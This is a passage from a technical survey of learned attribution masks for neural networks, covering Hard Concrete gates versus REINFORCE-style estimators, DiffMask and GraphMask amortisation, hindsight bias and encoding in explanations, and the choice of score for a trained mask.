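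| ARM | 2 forward | −0.05 | 0.28 |
| Hard Concrete | 1 forward, 1 backward | −0.046 | 0.047 |

ARM and leave-one-out remove nearly all the noise caused by a bad baseline, without requiring the average loss in advance. But they still multiply one difference in total loss by a number for each gate, so the noise from the other 24 gates remains.

REBAR deals with this noise more directly by combining REINFORCE with the relaxation. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) explains that REBAR subtracts the loss of a closely matched relaxed mask from the loss of the yes-or-no mask. The two losses rise and fall together, so most of the noise cancels. REBAR then adds back the average of what it subtracted, which it estimates mostly by backpropagation, so the result is unbiased. Each update needs the loss at three different masks. A related method, RELAX, trains an additional network to supply the quantity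 to subtract.

REBAR seems well suited to attribution because it uses a separate gradient for each gate without changing the binary objective. De Cao and colleagues tested none of these stronger estimators, so their result supports the Hard Concrete over a simple form of REINFORCE but not over unbiased estimators in general.

### A pruning test that the Hard Concrete lost

The best evidence against a general advantage comes from pruning. In *L0-ARM*, Li and Ji (2019) kept the pruning problem of Louizos and colleagues but replaced the Hard Concrete with ARM. They also tried AR, a noisier version of ARM that needs only one forward pass. The table shows the share of weights removed from the prunable layers, with accuracy in brackets. Each row uses the same penalty weight for all three methods.

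| Network and data | Hard Concrete | ARM | AR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 74.0% (98.6%) | 87.0% (98.3%) | 70.4% (98.3%) |
| LeNet-5, digits | 91.1% (99.1%) | 95.5% (99.1%) | 93.7% (98.8%) |
| Wide-ResNet, photographs in 10 classes | 0% (96.2%) | 49.5% (95.7%) | 49.5% (95.6%) |
| Wide-ResNet, photographs in 100 classes | 0% (81.3%) | 50.5% (80.7%) | 49.4% (80.5%) |

On LeNet-5, a small image classifier, ARM removed more weights than the Hard Concrete at the same accuracy. On the much larger Wide-ResNet, the Hard Concrete removed nothing. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* had reported the same failure. Louizos and colleagues had found that the expected computation fell while training this network, but that can happen when gates close on some draws and no gate closes permanently.

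The AR column shows that an unbiased estimator can still do worse than the Hard Concrete. On the fully connected network, AR removed fewer weights and was less accurate. When Li and Ji tuned the penalty for each layer, AR fell further behind, removing 77.1% of the weights while the Hard Concrete removed 90.0%.

The Wide-ResNet result also looks odd, because doubling the penalty changed the share of weights ARM removed only from 49.5% to 49.6% with 10 classes, and from 50.5% to 50.8% with 100. We would expect a larger change if the penalty were controlling the pruning. Li and Ji point out that about 70% of the gates were open at the start, so the initial settings alone can't explain a share near 50%. But they also made the gates much steeper, with a keep probability of $\mathrm{sigmoid}(7a)$, because they found the ordinary sigmoid ineffective. Steep gates move quickly to 0 or 1 and may then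 stay there, so some of the improvement could come from the steeper gates rather than from ARM's gradients.

Li and Ji's main reservation about ARM is the extra forward pass, which *Dynamic Narrowing of VAE Bottlenecks Using GECO and L0 Regularization* (2020) calls its only disadvantage. The extra pass matters less for attribution than for pruning. Pruning needs a backward pass anyway to train the weights, so ARM's second forward pass adds computation. To explain a frozen model with a fixed replacement vector, ARM needs two forward passes and no backward pass, which usually takes less compute than the Hard Concrete. DiffMask doesn't get this benefit because it also learns the replacement vector $b$, which requires backpropagation through the model.

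ARM's binary gates are also more valuable in attribution than in pruning, because a frozen model can't adapt to fractional gates. But the Hard Concrete gives each gate its own gradient, which helps most when many gates share one loss, as they do in a sentence. Pruning results can't show which advantage matters more for attribution.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on gradient estimators has mostly used other test problems. *GradInf* (2026) discusses four prominent estimators for layers of binary variables in variational autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and regenerate data. The four include leave-one-out REINFORCE and straight-through, but not the Hard Concrete.

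Wang and Bui, who also use variational autoencoders, study ReinMax, a refinement of the straight-through estimator. For a binary gate, ReinMax on average replaces $f(1) - f(0)$ with the mean of the slopes at 0 and 1, which is exact when the loss is quadratic.

This would fix the earlier example with loss $(2z - 1)^2$, where the Hard Concrete settled on a half-open gate. The slopes at the two ends are $-4$ and $+4$, which average to 0, the true difference in loss between an open and a closed gate. But it would not fix the curved loss on which straight-through failed, because the slope there has the wrong sign at both ends. ReinMax is also noisier. Wang and Bui measured a standard deviation of 7.4 for its gradients, against 2.7 for straight-through, and designed their variants to reduce this noise.

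Some interpretability researchers have gone back to hard masks without REINFORCE. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) learns masks to find circuits, small sets of a model's components that can perform a task alone. The masks are exactly 0 or 1 in the forward pass, while the backward pass uses the slope of a sigmoid, much like the straight-through estimator. At every level of task loss, the circuits were far smaller than those found by ranking components with gradient attribution. This result is good evidence that learning a mask works better than simple ranking, and it shows that a biased gradient can be good enough, but we can't infer from it how the method compares with the Hard Concrete or ARM.

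The published evidence that the Hard Concrete beats REINFORCE in attribution still comes mainly from De Cao and colleagues' test on one small classifier. The 25-gate calculation gives a good reason to expect the same result elsewhere, at least against simple baselines. For anyone starting a new project with a frozen model, a comparison with REBAR or ARM would take little compute and be worth running.

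### When REINFORCE is still needed

Backpropagation needs a differentiable path from the loss to the gates. There is no such path when a company offers its model only through an interface that returns text or probabilities, or when the quantity to explain is non-differentiable, such as whether a generated program passes its tests. REINFORCE, ARM and the leave-one-out baseline can still be used in these cases because they need only the value of the loss. REBAR can't, because it has to differentiate the loss at the relaxed mask.

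Sometimes a fractional gate has no meaning. We can mix a word's vector with a replacement vector, but we can't make 40% of a search engine call, and deleting 40% of a document doesn't test the effect of removing all of it. If the loss is differentiable, a hard mask with a surrogate gradient may still work, but that gradient describes a change that can never happen. REINFORCE is safer in such cases because it compares only possible runs.

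*MechRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to search for circuits through discrete removals. An agent starts with a graph of connections between a model's components. At each step it removes 1, 3, 10 or 30 connections, or every remaining connection out of one component, and then observes how faithfully the remaining graph reproduces the model's behaviour. Before the agent starts, a gradient-based attribution method narrows the search from about 32,000 connections to the 3,000 most promising.

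A non-differentiable target doesn't always require yes-or-no gates, however. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) looked for the changes to a model's weights responsible for a behaviour, as scored by a separate judge model. The judge's score has no usable gradient because it depends on sampled text, but the probability of producing a given text is a differentiable function of the mask. They therefore sampled several answers to each prompt, compared their scores within the group, and used the results to weight the gradient of each answer's log-probability. This applies REINFORCE to the text, while the mask stays continuous and is trained by ordinary backpropagation.

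## 2020 onwards: one gating network for all examples, or one mask for each

In the comparison with REINFORCE, every sentence had its own gate parameters, and each method optimised them from scratch. DiffMask and GraphMask normally train one gating network on a whole dataset and then apply it to new examples, which is called amortisation. Explaining a new example then takes little computation, because it needs no further optimisation. But the main reason for amortisation is to avoid hindsight bias, which is the removal of parts that the model used but that aren't needed to reproduce a prediction once it is known.

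### Counting digits

De Cao and colleagues built a task for which they knew what the model uses. The input is a sequence of up to ten digits and a query that names two digits, such as 8 and 1. The model must say whether the sequence contains more 8s than 1s. For the sequence 8 3 1 8 5 8 1, the answer is yes, because it contains three 8s and two 1s.

An exact search for the smallest sufficient mask keeps a single 8, because the answer is also yes when there is one 8 and no 1s. But the model answers more than 99% of test sequences correctly, which it couldn't do without counting every 8 and every 1.

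The model's first layer combines each digit with the query, and a recurrent layer then reads the results in order. When De Cao and colleagues plotted the first layer's outputs, the digits named in the query were clearly separated from the others. So the first layer marks the queried digits and the recurrent layer counts them. The correct attribution for the hidden states between the two layers gives every 8 and every 1 the same score and everything else zero.

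The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far each method's scores were from this attribution. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69. The divergence was 0.00 for DiffMask and 0.27 for both exact erasure and integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. It was 0.18 and 0.24 for two methods that inject noise into the model. For comparison, a method that puts its whole score on one digit when three matter has a divergence of 0.32.

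DiffMask's input masks also changed correctly with depth. At layer 0 they kept every digit, because the gates had no information about the query yet. After the first layer they kept only the 8s and 1s.

### Why the gating network can't keep just one 8

In DiffMask, the gate for a digit depends only on that digit's states. The first layer computes those states from the digit and the query alone, so two 8s in the same sequence have identical states. The gating network therefore can't single one out, because it must give both the same location parameter.

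For this query, the network therefore makes only three choices: whether to keep the 8s, whether to keep the 1s, and whether to keep the other digits. Dropping the 1s makes the model answer yes whenever there is an 8 (assuming that the replacement vector counts as neither digit), and dropping the 8s makes it always answer no. Either choice changes the prediction on many training sequences, whereas dropping the other digits changes none. The correct mask, which keeps only the 8s and 1s, is therefore the smallest one that preserves the predictions across the dataset.

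So the task partly guarantees the perfect score, but only because each gate's input is so limited. Shared training wouldn't be enough by itself, because a gating network that takes the whole sequence as input could learn to keep one 8 if the 8s outnumber the 1s and to keep nothing otherwise. That rule would also preserve the prediction on new sequences, with the same hindsight bias as the exact search.

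Schlichtkrull and colleagues use "amortisation" to require both that the gates share parameters across the dataset and that each gate use only information available to the model when it computes the gated part. They criticise an earlier method for breaking the second requirement, because its trained network could use layers above the one it was masking.

### GraphMask

GraphMask applies these rules to graph networks, and its experiments are the fullest test of amortisation. In each layer of a graph network, every node receives messages from its neighbours and combines them into a new state. Each message depends on the previous states of the two nodes and the type of edge between them. GraphMask gates every message at every layer and mixes it with that layer's replacement vector, as DiffMask does with hidden states.

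In GraphMask, a small network takes the message and the states of the two nodes as input and outputs the gate's location. GraphMask also runs the model twice, but it masks every layer in the second run, so a change in a lower layer carries through to the layers above.

Each GraphMask gate starts with a keep probability of about 0.93, given a temperature of 1/3, an initial bias of 2 and the stretch limits from PyTorch Geometric's version. GraphMask can start its gates less open than DiffMask's votes because it doesn't multiply its gates together.

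Training adds the gates one layer at a time, starting from the top. Schlichtkrull and colleagues report only that this helped. A plausible reason is that the top gates can learn while the layers below still have all their messages.

### Counting coloured edges

Their synthetic task is the digit task on a graph. Between 6 and 12 outer nodes each connect to a central node by a coloured edge, and the model has to predict whether one colour in the query is more common than the other. The model has a single graph layer and gets every example right, so it must use all the edges of the two queried colours. No other edges should affect its prediction. The table compares the edges each method chooses with this known set.

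| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, separate gates for each example | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, amortised | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

The top three methods all optimise a mask for each example. (GNNExplainer, an earlier method for graph networks, uses soft gates.) These three methods rarely keep a wrong edge but miss most of the right ones. This is because one edge of the first colour is enough to preserve the answer when that colour is more common, and the mask can drop every edge when it isn't.

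The two GraphMask rows are the most direct evidence for amortisation, since both versions use Hard Concrete gates and the same objective. But the task design helps amortisation, as it does in the digit task. All edges of one colour in a given graph carry the same message, so the shared network can't distinguish between them.

The information bottleneck row shows that amortisation isn't enough. Schlichtkrull and colleagues adapted the information bottleneck method so that one network, trained on the whole dataset, read the same states and messages as GraphMask's, but it reached only 52.6. The adapted method used soft gates, random noise instead of a learned replacement vector, and a different penalty. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered most.

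Integrated gradients did surprisingly well for a method that trains no masks, but it needed a cut-off score chosen using the correct answers. Its scores varied so much with the number of edges that no single cut-off always worked.

### Two language tasks

The first real model answers questions from WikiHop, a dataset with evidence spread over several documents. The model uses a graph whose nodes are mentions of people, places and other entities. Edges connect mentions that have the same wording, appear in the same document or refer to the same thing, and a fourth type connects every remaining pair. GraphMask kept 27% of the edges across three layers, and accuracy fell from 59.0% to 58.6%.

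Nobody knows the correct attribution, so Schlichtkrull and colleagues checked the methods indirectly. They removed all the edges in one layer at a time, measured how much accuracy fell, and compared this with how each method distributes its scores or kept edges across the layers.

| | Bottom layer | Middle layer | Top layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost without the layer's edges | 25.9 points | 17.4 points | 7.0 points |
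| GraphMask, amortised | 51.6% | 28.8% | 19.6% |
| GraphMask, separate gates for each example | 0.4% | 8.6% | 91.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 11.3% | 33.0% | 55.7% |
| GNNExplainer | 4.3% | 11.9% | 83.8% |

Only the amortised version ranks the layers in the same order as the accuracy test. The percentages needn't match the losses closely, because a few edges in a layer could matter a great deal. But a mask that keeps almost nothing in the bottom layer is hard to reconcile with a 26-point loss.

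They attributed the pattern in GNNExplainer to hindsight bias. In most cases, GNNExplainer kept only top-layer edges leading into the predicted answer. These edges were enough to reproduce the prediction, but choosing them requires already knowing the answer.

The amortised masks don't favour the winning answer in this way. They connect the predicted entity to the question's entity in 72.1% of cases and the average candidate to it in 69.2%, so they apparently also keep the evidence about rival answers. We would expect this from a model that compares candidates before choosing one.

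The model seems to rely on edges between mentions of the same thing when the mentions are worded differently. GraphMask kept some of these edges, and only 2.3% of those it kept duplicated an edge between mentions with the same wording, compared with 32.4% in the dataset as a whole. Earlier research had suggested that these edges were of little use, because removing them barely changed the model's accuracy.

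On the second task, semantic role labelling, GraphMask kept 4% of the messages in a model with both recurrent and graph layers, and 16% in a model with only graph layers.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues removed random portions of the edges that GraphMask kept, to check that the models needed those edges. The table gives accuracy for WikiHop and F1 for role labelling.

| Share of kept edges still present | WikiHop | Roles, with recurrent layers | Roles, graph layers only |
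|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no mask | 59.0 | 87.1 | 83.8 |
| 100% | 58.6 | 86.6 | 83.1 |
| 75% | 55.2 | 83.1 | 74.4 |
| 50% | 52.8 | 74.3 | 66.1 |
| 25% | 47.7 | 68.9 | 58.9 |
| 0% | 45.2 | 63.8 | 56.5 |

In the graph-only model, GraphMask removes 84% of all edges and lowers F1 by 0.7 points, while removing a quarter of the kept edges lowers it by 8.7 points. This is strong evidence that the masks don't keep large numbers of useless edges. But this test can't rule out hindsight bias. The erasure search in the colour task would pass it easily, because removing the single edge it keeps changes the answer.

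The masks were fairly stable. Across five random seeds on WikiHop, Fleiss' kappa was 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With 27% of edges kept, this means a second run drops about a quarter of the edges the first run kept. In role labelling, kappa was 0.79 with recurrent layers and 0.74 without.

### When the replacement vector contains the answer

The DiffMask paper doesn't include a per-example version of the digit test, but De Cao and colleagues did train hidden-state masks on single sentences for a BERT sentiment classifier. Those masks removed every hidden state at every layer.

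The replacement vector $b$ explains this. It has as many dimensions as a hidden state, so training can shape it freely. To preserve one "positive" prediction, gradient descent can find a $b$ that alone makes the later layers output "positive". Every gate can then close, giving an $L_0$ of 0 with hardly any divergence.

A shared $b$ can't do this for a whole dataset. Suppose the classifier is 98% sure that one sentence is positive and 98% sure that another, equally long, is negative. Replacing every state with $b$ gives both sentences the same output. The best compromise is to predict 50% for both, which gives each a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.6. De Cao and colleagues set the limit at 0.5 for this experiment, so some gates have to stay open.

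Masks fitted to a single example can also go wrong without a tailored $b$. In question answering, exact search kept the answer and dropped everything else, including the question, and DiffMask produced similar masks without amortisation. If the answer, such as "Stanford University", is the only text left, the model will select it.

### Predictions encoded in the mask

The most serious objection to amortised masks is that they can encode the prediction, as in the one-pixel explanations of handwritten digits. Jethani and colleagues proposed a test for this, EVAL-X, which trains a separate classifier on inputs with a random half of the features removed, so the pattern of removal carries no information about the label. The one-pixel method was 96.0% accurate with its own classifier but 11.4% accurate with EVAL-X, about the same as guessing. Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the selecting network with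 a classifier of this kind. It was 93.8% accurate with its own classifier and 86.7% accurate with EVAL-X. REAL-X learns its masks using yes-or-no gates and REBAR gradients instead of the Hard Concrete.

A frozen model can't learn an arbitrary code like the pixel's position, but it already responds to some codes. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, describe reviews of the form "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." An explanation method can use "not great" to detect that the review is negative and then select "terrible", which is about the day. A frozen sentiment classifier shown only "terrible" will probably still predict a negative review. The mask would then meet DiffMask's constraint by keeping one word, even though that word isn't what makes the review negative.

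Let $v$ be the set of features that the mask keeps, $x_v$ their values and $E_v$ the event that the mask keeps exactly this set. Puli and colleagues say that an explanation encodes if the label $y$ still depends on $E_v$ once we know $x_v$.

Their example has three random bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label equals $a$ with probability 0.9 if $c = 1$, and $b$ with probability 0.9 if $c = 0$. An explanation selects $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$, but never includes $c$. Someone who knows only the value of $a$ can predict the label correctly with probability 0.7. This rises to 0.9 if they also know that the explanation selected $a$, because the selection shows that $c = 1$.

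Hindsight bias in the digit task fits this definition. A single 8 is weak evidence of whether 8s outnumber 1s, but an exact search keeps a single 8 only when they do.

Read strictly, though, the correct mask also fails the definition. In De Cao and colleagues' data, when a two-digit sequence starts with an 8, the second digit is a 1 a quarter of the time, so the answer is yes with probability 0.75. If we learn that the correct mask kept only the first digit, we know that the second isn't a 1 and the answer is certainly yes, so the selection has added information. However, it is ambiguous which digits the model used, since it had to check that the second wasn't a 1 and in that sense used both.

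Puli and colleagues prove that two popular tests, ROAR and FRESH, can give an encoding explanation the best possible score. *Don't be fooled* (2023) also warns that evaluation with classifiers retrained on masked inputs can reward methods that hide the label in the locations of removed features.

EVAL-X does better, because only an explanation that doesn't encode can reach its best score. But when explanations may show just one feature, it gives a higher score to the encoding explanation in the three-bit example than to one that always shows $c$. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) selected words from film reviews by how strongly they go with the predicted label, using only the model's predictions, and EVAL-X failed to flag the resulting explanations of 10 to 100 words.

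Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, ranks every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does. They used it to detect encoding in explanations written by a language model. The prompt had asked the model to avoid encoding, according to the conference abstract of *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. But a mask that always keeps the first digit never encodes, so STRIPE-X must rank it above the correct mask in the digit task, even though the first-digit mask explains almost nothing.

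The best protection for DiffMask and GraphMask is to limit what the gates can read. This works perfectly in the two counting tasks, because a gate has no information about other digits or edges. It works less well in BERT, because each token's states also contain information from the rest of the sentence and, near the top, the prediction itself. Training one gating network on all examples doesn't stop the gates from using the prediction, since a network can learn the rule "keep a word that matches the prediction" from a dataset. Masks from lower layers are therefore safer. A small classifier trained to predict the model's output from the states that the gates read would show roughly at which layer those states start to reveal the prediction.

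In question answering, one result suggests that DiffMask doesn't simply encode BERT's prediction. When BERT chose a wrong answer, the masks still kept the tokens of the correct answer about 60% of the time, whereas a mask that only encoded the prediction would have dropped them.

### Inputs that the model never saw in training

Keeping the explained model frozen avoids encoding, but a frozen model may behave strangely on masked inputs. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) identifies both problems as ones to overcome: encoding when the selector and the classifier train together, and artefacts when a normally trained classifier receives masked inputs.

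The second complaint is usually that we can't tell whether a prediction changed because information was missing or because the input was unusual. Hase and colleagues don't find this convincing. They argue that for a given trained model, replacing the words did change the output, and there are no separate causes to tell apart. Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, whereas in their placeholder example it reflects the model's random starting weights. They call explanations that break this expectation "socially misaligned".

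In GraphMask's results, the WikiHop model had an accuracy of 45.2% with all edges removed from every layer, but 33.1% with only the bottom layer's edges removed. If both tests removed edges in the same way, the intact upper layers made the predictions worse, presumably because they received states unlike those in training. If one test used the learned replacement vectors and the other deleted the messages outright, the gap shows how much the replacement matters. Either way, the 26-point loss from removing the bottom layer's edges isn't purely a measure of lost information.

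Learning the replacement vector doesn't fully answer this objection (see the first section). The stability tests don't address it either, because De Cao et al. and Schlichtkrull et al. changed the random seed of the gating networks, while the objection concerns the seed of the explained model. Testing it would require training the same model several times, fitting a gating network to each copy, and comparing the masks.

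Amortisation doesn't help, because a shared gating network produces masked inputs that are just as unusual as those from masks learned separately for each example. EVAL-X uses a classifier trained on masked inputs, but this doesn't solve the problem for someone who wants to explain a particular model. The classifier is a different model, and Hase and colleagues point out that its behaviour may not reflect that of the model being explained.

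Their own remedy, training the model on masked inputs too, made such inputs far less out-of-distribution than any choice of replacement for the masked tokens did. For every training example, they added a copy with the same label and only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens left. Where retraining is possible, this would combine well with DiffMask. One could train the classifier on random masks, which carry no information about the label for it to learn, and then freeze it before training the gating network.

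Hase and colleagues nevertheless search for a separate mask for each example. One of their measures, sufficiency, gives high scores to masks that preserve the model's confidence with few tokens, so a single 8 counts as an excellent explanation. Sufficiency is also the right measure for finding out what would have been enough to get the same answer, for example to learn how easily a model can be triggered. The counting tasks favour a shared gating network for finding out what the model used, provided that its gates don't have access to the answer.

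## 2020 to 2023: sampled masks in training, averaged scores afterwards

DiffMask and GraphMask sample masks only during training, because explaining the same input twice with sampled masks could give different results. After training, they drop the noise and assign one fixed score to each token, hidden state or edge.

The explained model receives different inputs during training and afterwards. Suppose that during training the gate on "film" has $a = -2$, $\tau = 0.5$, $l = -0.1$ and $r = 1.1$, as in the Hard Concrete section's example. In about 69% of draws, the gate is exactly 0 and the model runs with the replacement vector in place of "film", so the divergence measures the effect of fully removing the word.

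When DiffMask scores a new sentence, it runs the model once, on the complete sentence. The gating networks turn the model's hidden states into location parameters, and a formula turns these into scores. DiffMask does not check at this stage whether the model would make the same prediction without the low-scoring words.

### Four numbers from one gate

De Cao et al. and Schlichtkrull et al. both define the score as the expectation of sampling a non-zero mask. Taken literally, this is the average of a variable that is 1 when the gate is non-zero and 0 otherwise, which is the keep probability. It is easily misread as the average size of the gate, and there are two other reasonable ways to turn a gate into one number. The four numbers are quite different for the gate on "film".

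| Number | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep probability | 0.31 | How often does any part of the word get through? |
| Expected gate value | 0.13 | How much of the word gets through on average? |
| Median sample | 0 | Do at least half of the draws remove the word completely? |
| Noise-free gate | 0.04 | What fixed value should a finished, pruned network use? |

The keep probability treats a gate of 0.01 and a gate of 1 alike.

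The expected gate value does depend on size. For any variable between 0 and 1, the average equals the area under the curve $P(z > t)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[z] = \int_0^1 P(z > t)\, dt = \int_0^1 \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(a - \tau \log\frac{t-l}{r-t}\right) dt .$$

The curve starts at the keep probability, 0.31, at $t = 0$ and falls to 0.04, the probability of a fully open gate, at $t = 1$. The expected gate value always lies between these two probabilities.

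The median sample comes from setting $u = 0.5$ in the sampling formula. It is 0 whenever the keep probability is at most 0.5.

Louizos and colleagues use the noise-free gate when they run a pruned network after training:

$$\hat{z} = \min\big(1, \max(0,\ \mathrm{sigmoid}(a)\,(r-l) + l)\big).$$

This looks like the median sample but omits the temperature, so the sigmoid's input is $-2$ instead of $-4$ and the gate is 0.04 instead of 0. At these settings, every gate with $a$ between about $-2.4$ and $-1.2$ is closed in most draws but slightly open in the finished network. This does little harm in pruning, but in attribution a gate of 0.04 can still let information about the word reach the model.

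All four numbers rise with $a$ or stay level, so for single gates with the same settings they rank words in the same order, apart from ties. The choice of number matters when we apply a cut-off. At 0.1, we would keep "film" if we used the keep probability or the expected gate value, but drop it if we used either of the other two.

### Scores that combine several votes

DiffMask keeps a token only if all its votes are non-zero, so if the noise is independent across votes, the token's keep probability is the product of the votes' keep probabilities. Expected gate values also multiply, but medians don't. For example, two votes that are each non-zero in 60% of draws both have a median above 0, but their product is non-zero in only 36% of draws, so its median is 0.

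With several votes, the keep probability and the expected gate value can also rank tokens differently by importance. Here are two tokens with two votes each, at the same settings as the gate on "film".

| Token | Keep probability of each vote | Combined keep probability | Combined expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 and 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

Token B gets through more often, but less of it gets through on average.

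Multiplication also lowers a token's score when every layer is more likely to keep the token than remove it. If 25 keep probabilities are each 0.97, the combined score is only 0.47.

### The keep probability in DiffMask and GraphMask

Both 2020 methods use the keep probability as the score because any non-zero gate can leak information. This makes low scores easier to interpret than high ones. A score of 0.01 means that 99% of draws removed the token completely, but a score of 0.99 can come from gates that were barely open or fully open.

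A near-zero score on a hidden state shows only that the later layers could usually make the prediction without it. De Cao and colleagues make the stronger claim that the model doesn't use that state for its prediction.

De Cao and colleagues ran one test of DiffMask with a known answer. BERT's sentiment classifier makes its prediction from the information collected in the last hidden state of a marker at the start of the sentence, so that state must matter. DiffMask gave it the highest score in 99% of validation sentences, compared with 71% for the information bottleneck method. The marker could be removed from the input without changing the prediction, however, apparently because BERT can fill it in when it is missing.

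Some of the published heatmaps average or rescale the scores further. For the question about the Broncos, the summary heatmap averages each token's score over all the layers that the gates can take as input. In a comparison of methods on hidden states, De Cao and colleagues divide each layer's scores by the largest score in that layer. A layer whose states all have keep probabilities of 0.02 would then look as important as one whose states are always kept.

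### The expected gate value in VISION DIFFMASK

Nalmpantis and colleagues also sample gates in training, but afterwards they use each gate's expected value to get a smoother map of the image. Their introduction instead describes each gate as predicting a probability, which sounds more like the keep probability. They multiply the expected values of the 14 gates for each patch, then interpolate between patches to get a score for every pixel. A pixel halfway between a patch scoring 1 and a patch scoring 0 gets about 0.5, although no gate had that value.

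They tested faithfulness by counting red patches mixed with patches of six other colours. The classifier learned the task in eight passes through the data, and VISION DIFFMASK then trained for 100 passes, which took nine minutes. Its maps consistently selected either all the red patches or all the others, while three other methods sometimes failed to do so.

But the paper shows only example images and reports no success rate for any method. Counting the grids on which the map selects exactly one of the two correct sets would be easy and would make the claim much stronger.

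A separate, quantitative test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, compared the method with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients; attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers; and a method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf that passes relevance back from the output. The researchers removed parts of each image in order of importance and recorded the classifier's accuracy and the divergence from its original output. The table gives the areas under the resulting curves.

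| Removed first | Measure | VISION DIFFMASK | Grad-CAM | Attention rollout | Chefer, Gur and Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least important | Divergence (lower is better) | 17.4 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 31.2 |
| Least important | Accuracy (higher is better) | 21.8 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 17.1 |
| Most important | Divergence (higher is better) | 39.3 | 43.6 | 23.5 | 50.5 |
| Most important | Accuracy (lower is better) | 12.9 | 12.6 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

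VISION DIFFMASK is clearly the best at finding parts the classifier can do without, but it comes third of four when the most important parts are removed first. Nalmpantis and colleagues explain that its scores collapse to hard boundaries. Nearly all the patches of an aeroplane get about the same high score, so the map doesn't show which of them to remove first. The expected gate value was supposed to give a smoother map, but it has little effect when most gates are almost fully open or closed. The visible smoothness probably comes mostly from the interpolation.

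Training also failed from some random starting points, even with the best settings. When too many patches were masked at the start, the multiplier could fall to 0, and gradient descent then masked the whole image.

### Rounded gates in PyTorch Geometric

PyTorch Geometric 2.6.0 rounds the gates both in training and when it explains a prediction. For an explanation, it computes each gate without sampling noise or the temperature, rounds it, and averages the results over the layers. In a three-layer network, an edge can therefore score only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

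The cut-off is again the midpoint between the smallest and largest gate in the layer, so an edge's score depends on the other edges. This can have strange results:

- An edge with a location of 1.5 has a keep probability of 0.89 and a noise-free gate of 0.94. If every other gate in the layer is 1, the cut-off is 0.97 and the edge scores 0.
- An edge with a location of $-1.5$ has a keep probability of 0.29 and a noise-free gate of 0.06. If every other gate in the layer is 0, the cut-off is 0.03 and the edge scores 1.
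- If every gate in a layer is fully open, the cut-off is 1. No gate exceeds it, so every edge scores 0.

A fixed cut-off of 0.5 would avoid all three.

The code also differs from the published GraphMask in ways that affect what the scores mean. It trains a new gating network on a single graph for every explanation, so it loses most of the protection against hindsight bias that comes from training on a whole dataset. It resets the Lagrange multiplier to its starting value at every step, which in effect turns the constraint into a fixed penalty. It normalises every message and sets negative entries to 0, even when the gate is open, so the explained model may not compute what it normally does. GraphMask's published results are therefore weak evidence that this code explains predictions well.

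### Running the model on an averaged mask

A mask made of expected gate values never removes a token completely, because the expected value is above 0 at every location. For "film", the masked token would be $0.13\,x + 0.87\,b$, a blend that can still reveal the word.

Such a mask also differs from the ones sampled in training. The gate on "film" is fractional in 27% of draws. If ten words had gates like this, all ten would be fractional in only about two draws in a million, but all ten are always fractional in the averaged mask. Good results on sampled masks therefore don't show that the model would behave the same way on the averaged mask.

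The two can differ even when the model handles blended inputs perfectly well. Take the two-word review "superb, gripping" and a classifier whose log-odds for "positive" are

$$8z_1 + 8z_2 - 4 .$$

Either word alone is enough for a positive prediction. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each gate be a fair coin flip.

| Words present | Share of draws | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 0.02 |
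| One | 50% | 0.98 |
| Both | 25% | Almost 1 |

The average output over the masks is 0.75. The average mask has both gates at 0.5, which gives log-odds of $4 + 4 - 4 = 4$ and an output of 0.98. A quarter of the real masks reverse the prediction, but running the model on the average mask does not reveal this.

The output at the average mask can also be too low. If each gate is open in 10% of draws, the average output is 0.20, but the output at the average mask is 0.08. With independent gates, the two always agree only if the output changes linearly with each gate while the others stay fixed. The sigmoid breaks this condition here, and a deep network has many more nonlinear steps.

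The gap is even larger in the divergence, which is what training limits. With fair coin flips, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original prediction averages 1.01 over the sampled masks but is 0.02 at the average mask. If the limit were 0.1, the average mask would meet it, while the sampled masks' average divergence would be about ten times too high. For any classifier that, like this one, adds up evidence, the average mask looks at least as faithful as the sampled masks do on average. In a deep network it can look less faithful, for example if a blend of a word's vector and the replacement vector resembles some other word.

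### Three ways to check a trained mask

The problem mostly disappears if training drives every gate close to 0 or 1, as it did in GraphMask, because the four numbers then nearly agree. But small probabilities add up when there are many gates. If a graph has 1,000 edges, each with a keep probability of 0.01, a sampled mask keeps about ten of them. All 1,000 look removable from their scores, but the model almost never ran with all of them removed during training.

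A more direct check is to choose a cut-off, set every gate to 0 or 1, and run the model again. This tests one set of removals, which is also what most readers expect an explanation to describe. A keep probability of 0.5 is a natural cut-off because each gate then does what it does in most draws, either keeping or removing its input. The resulting mask may still be atypical. If all 25 words of a sentence have a keep probability of 0.4, thresholding removes every word, while a typical draw leaves about ten at least partly present. Running the model again would reveal any damage, so thresholding alone isn't enough. Researchers who train soft masks to find circuits and then evaluate hard ones face the same issue.

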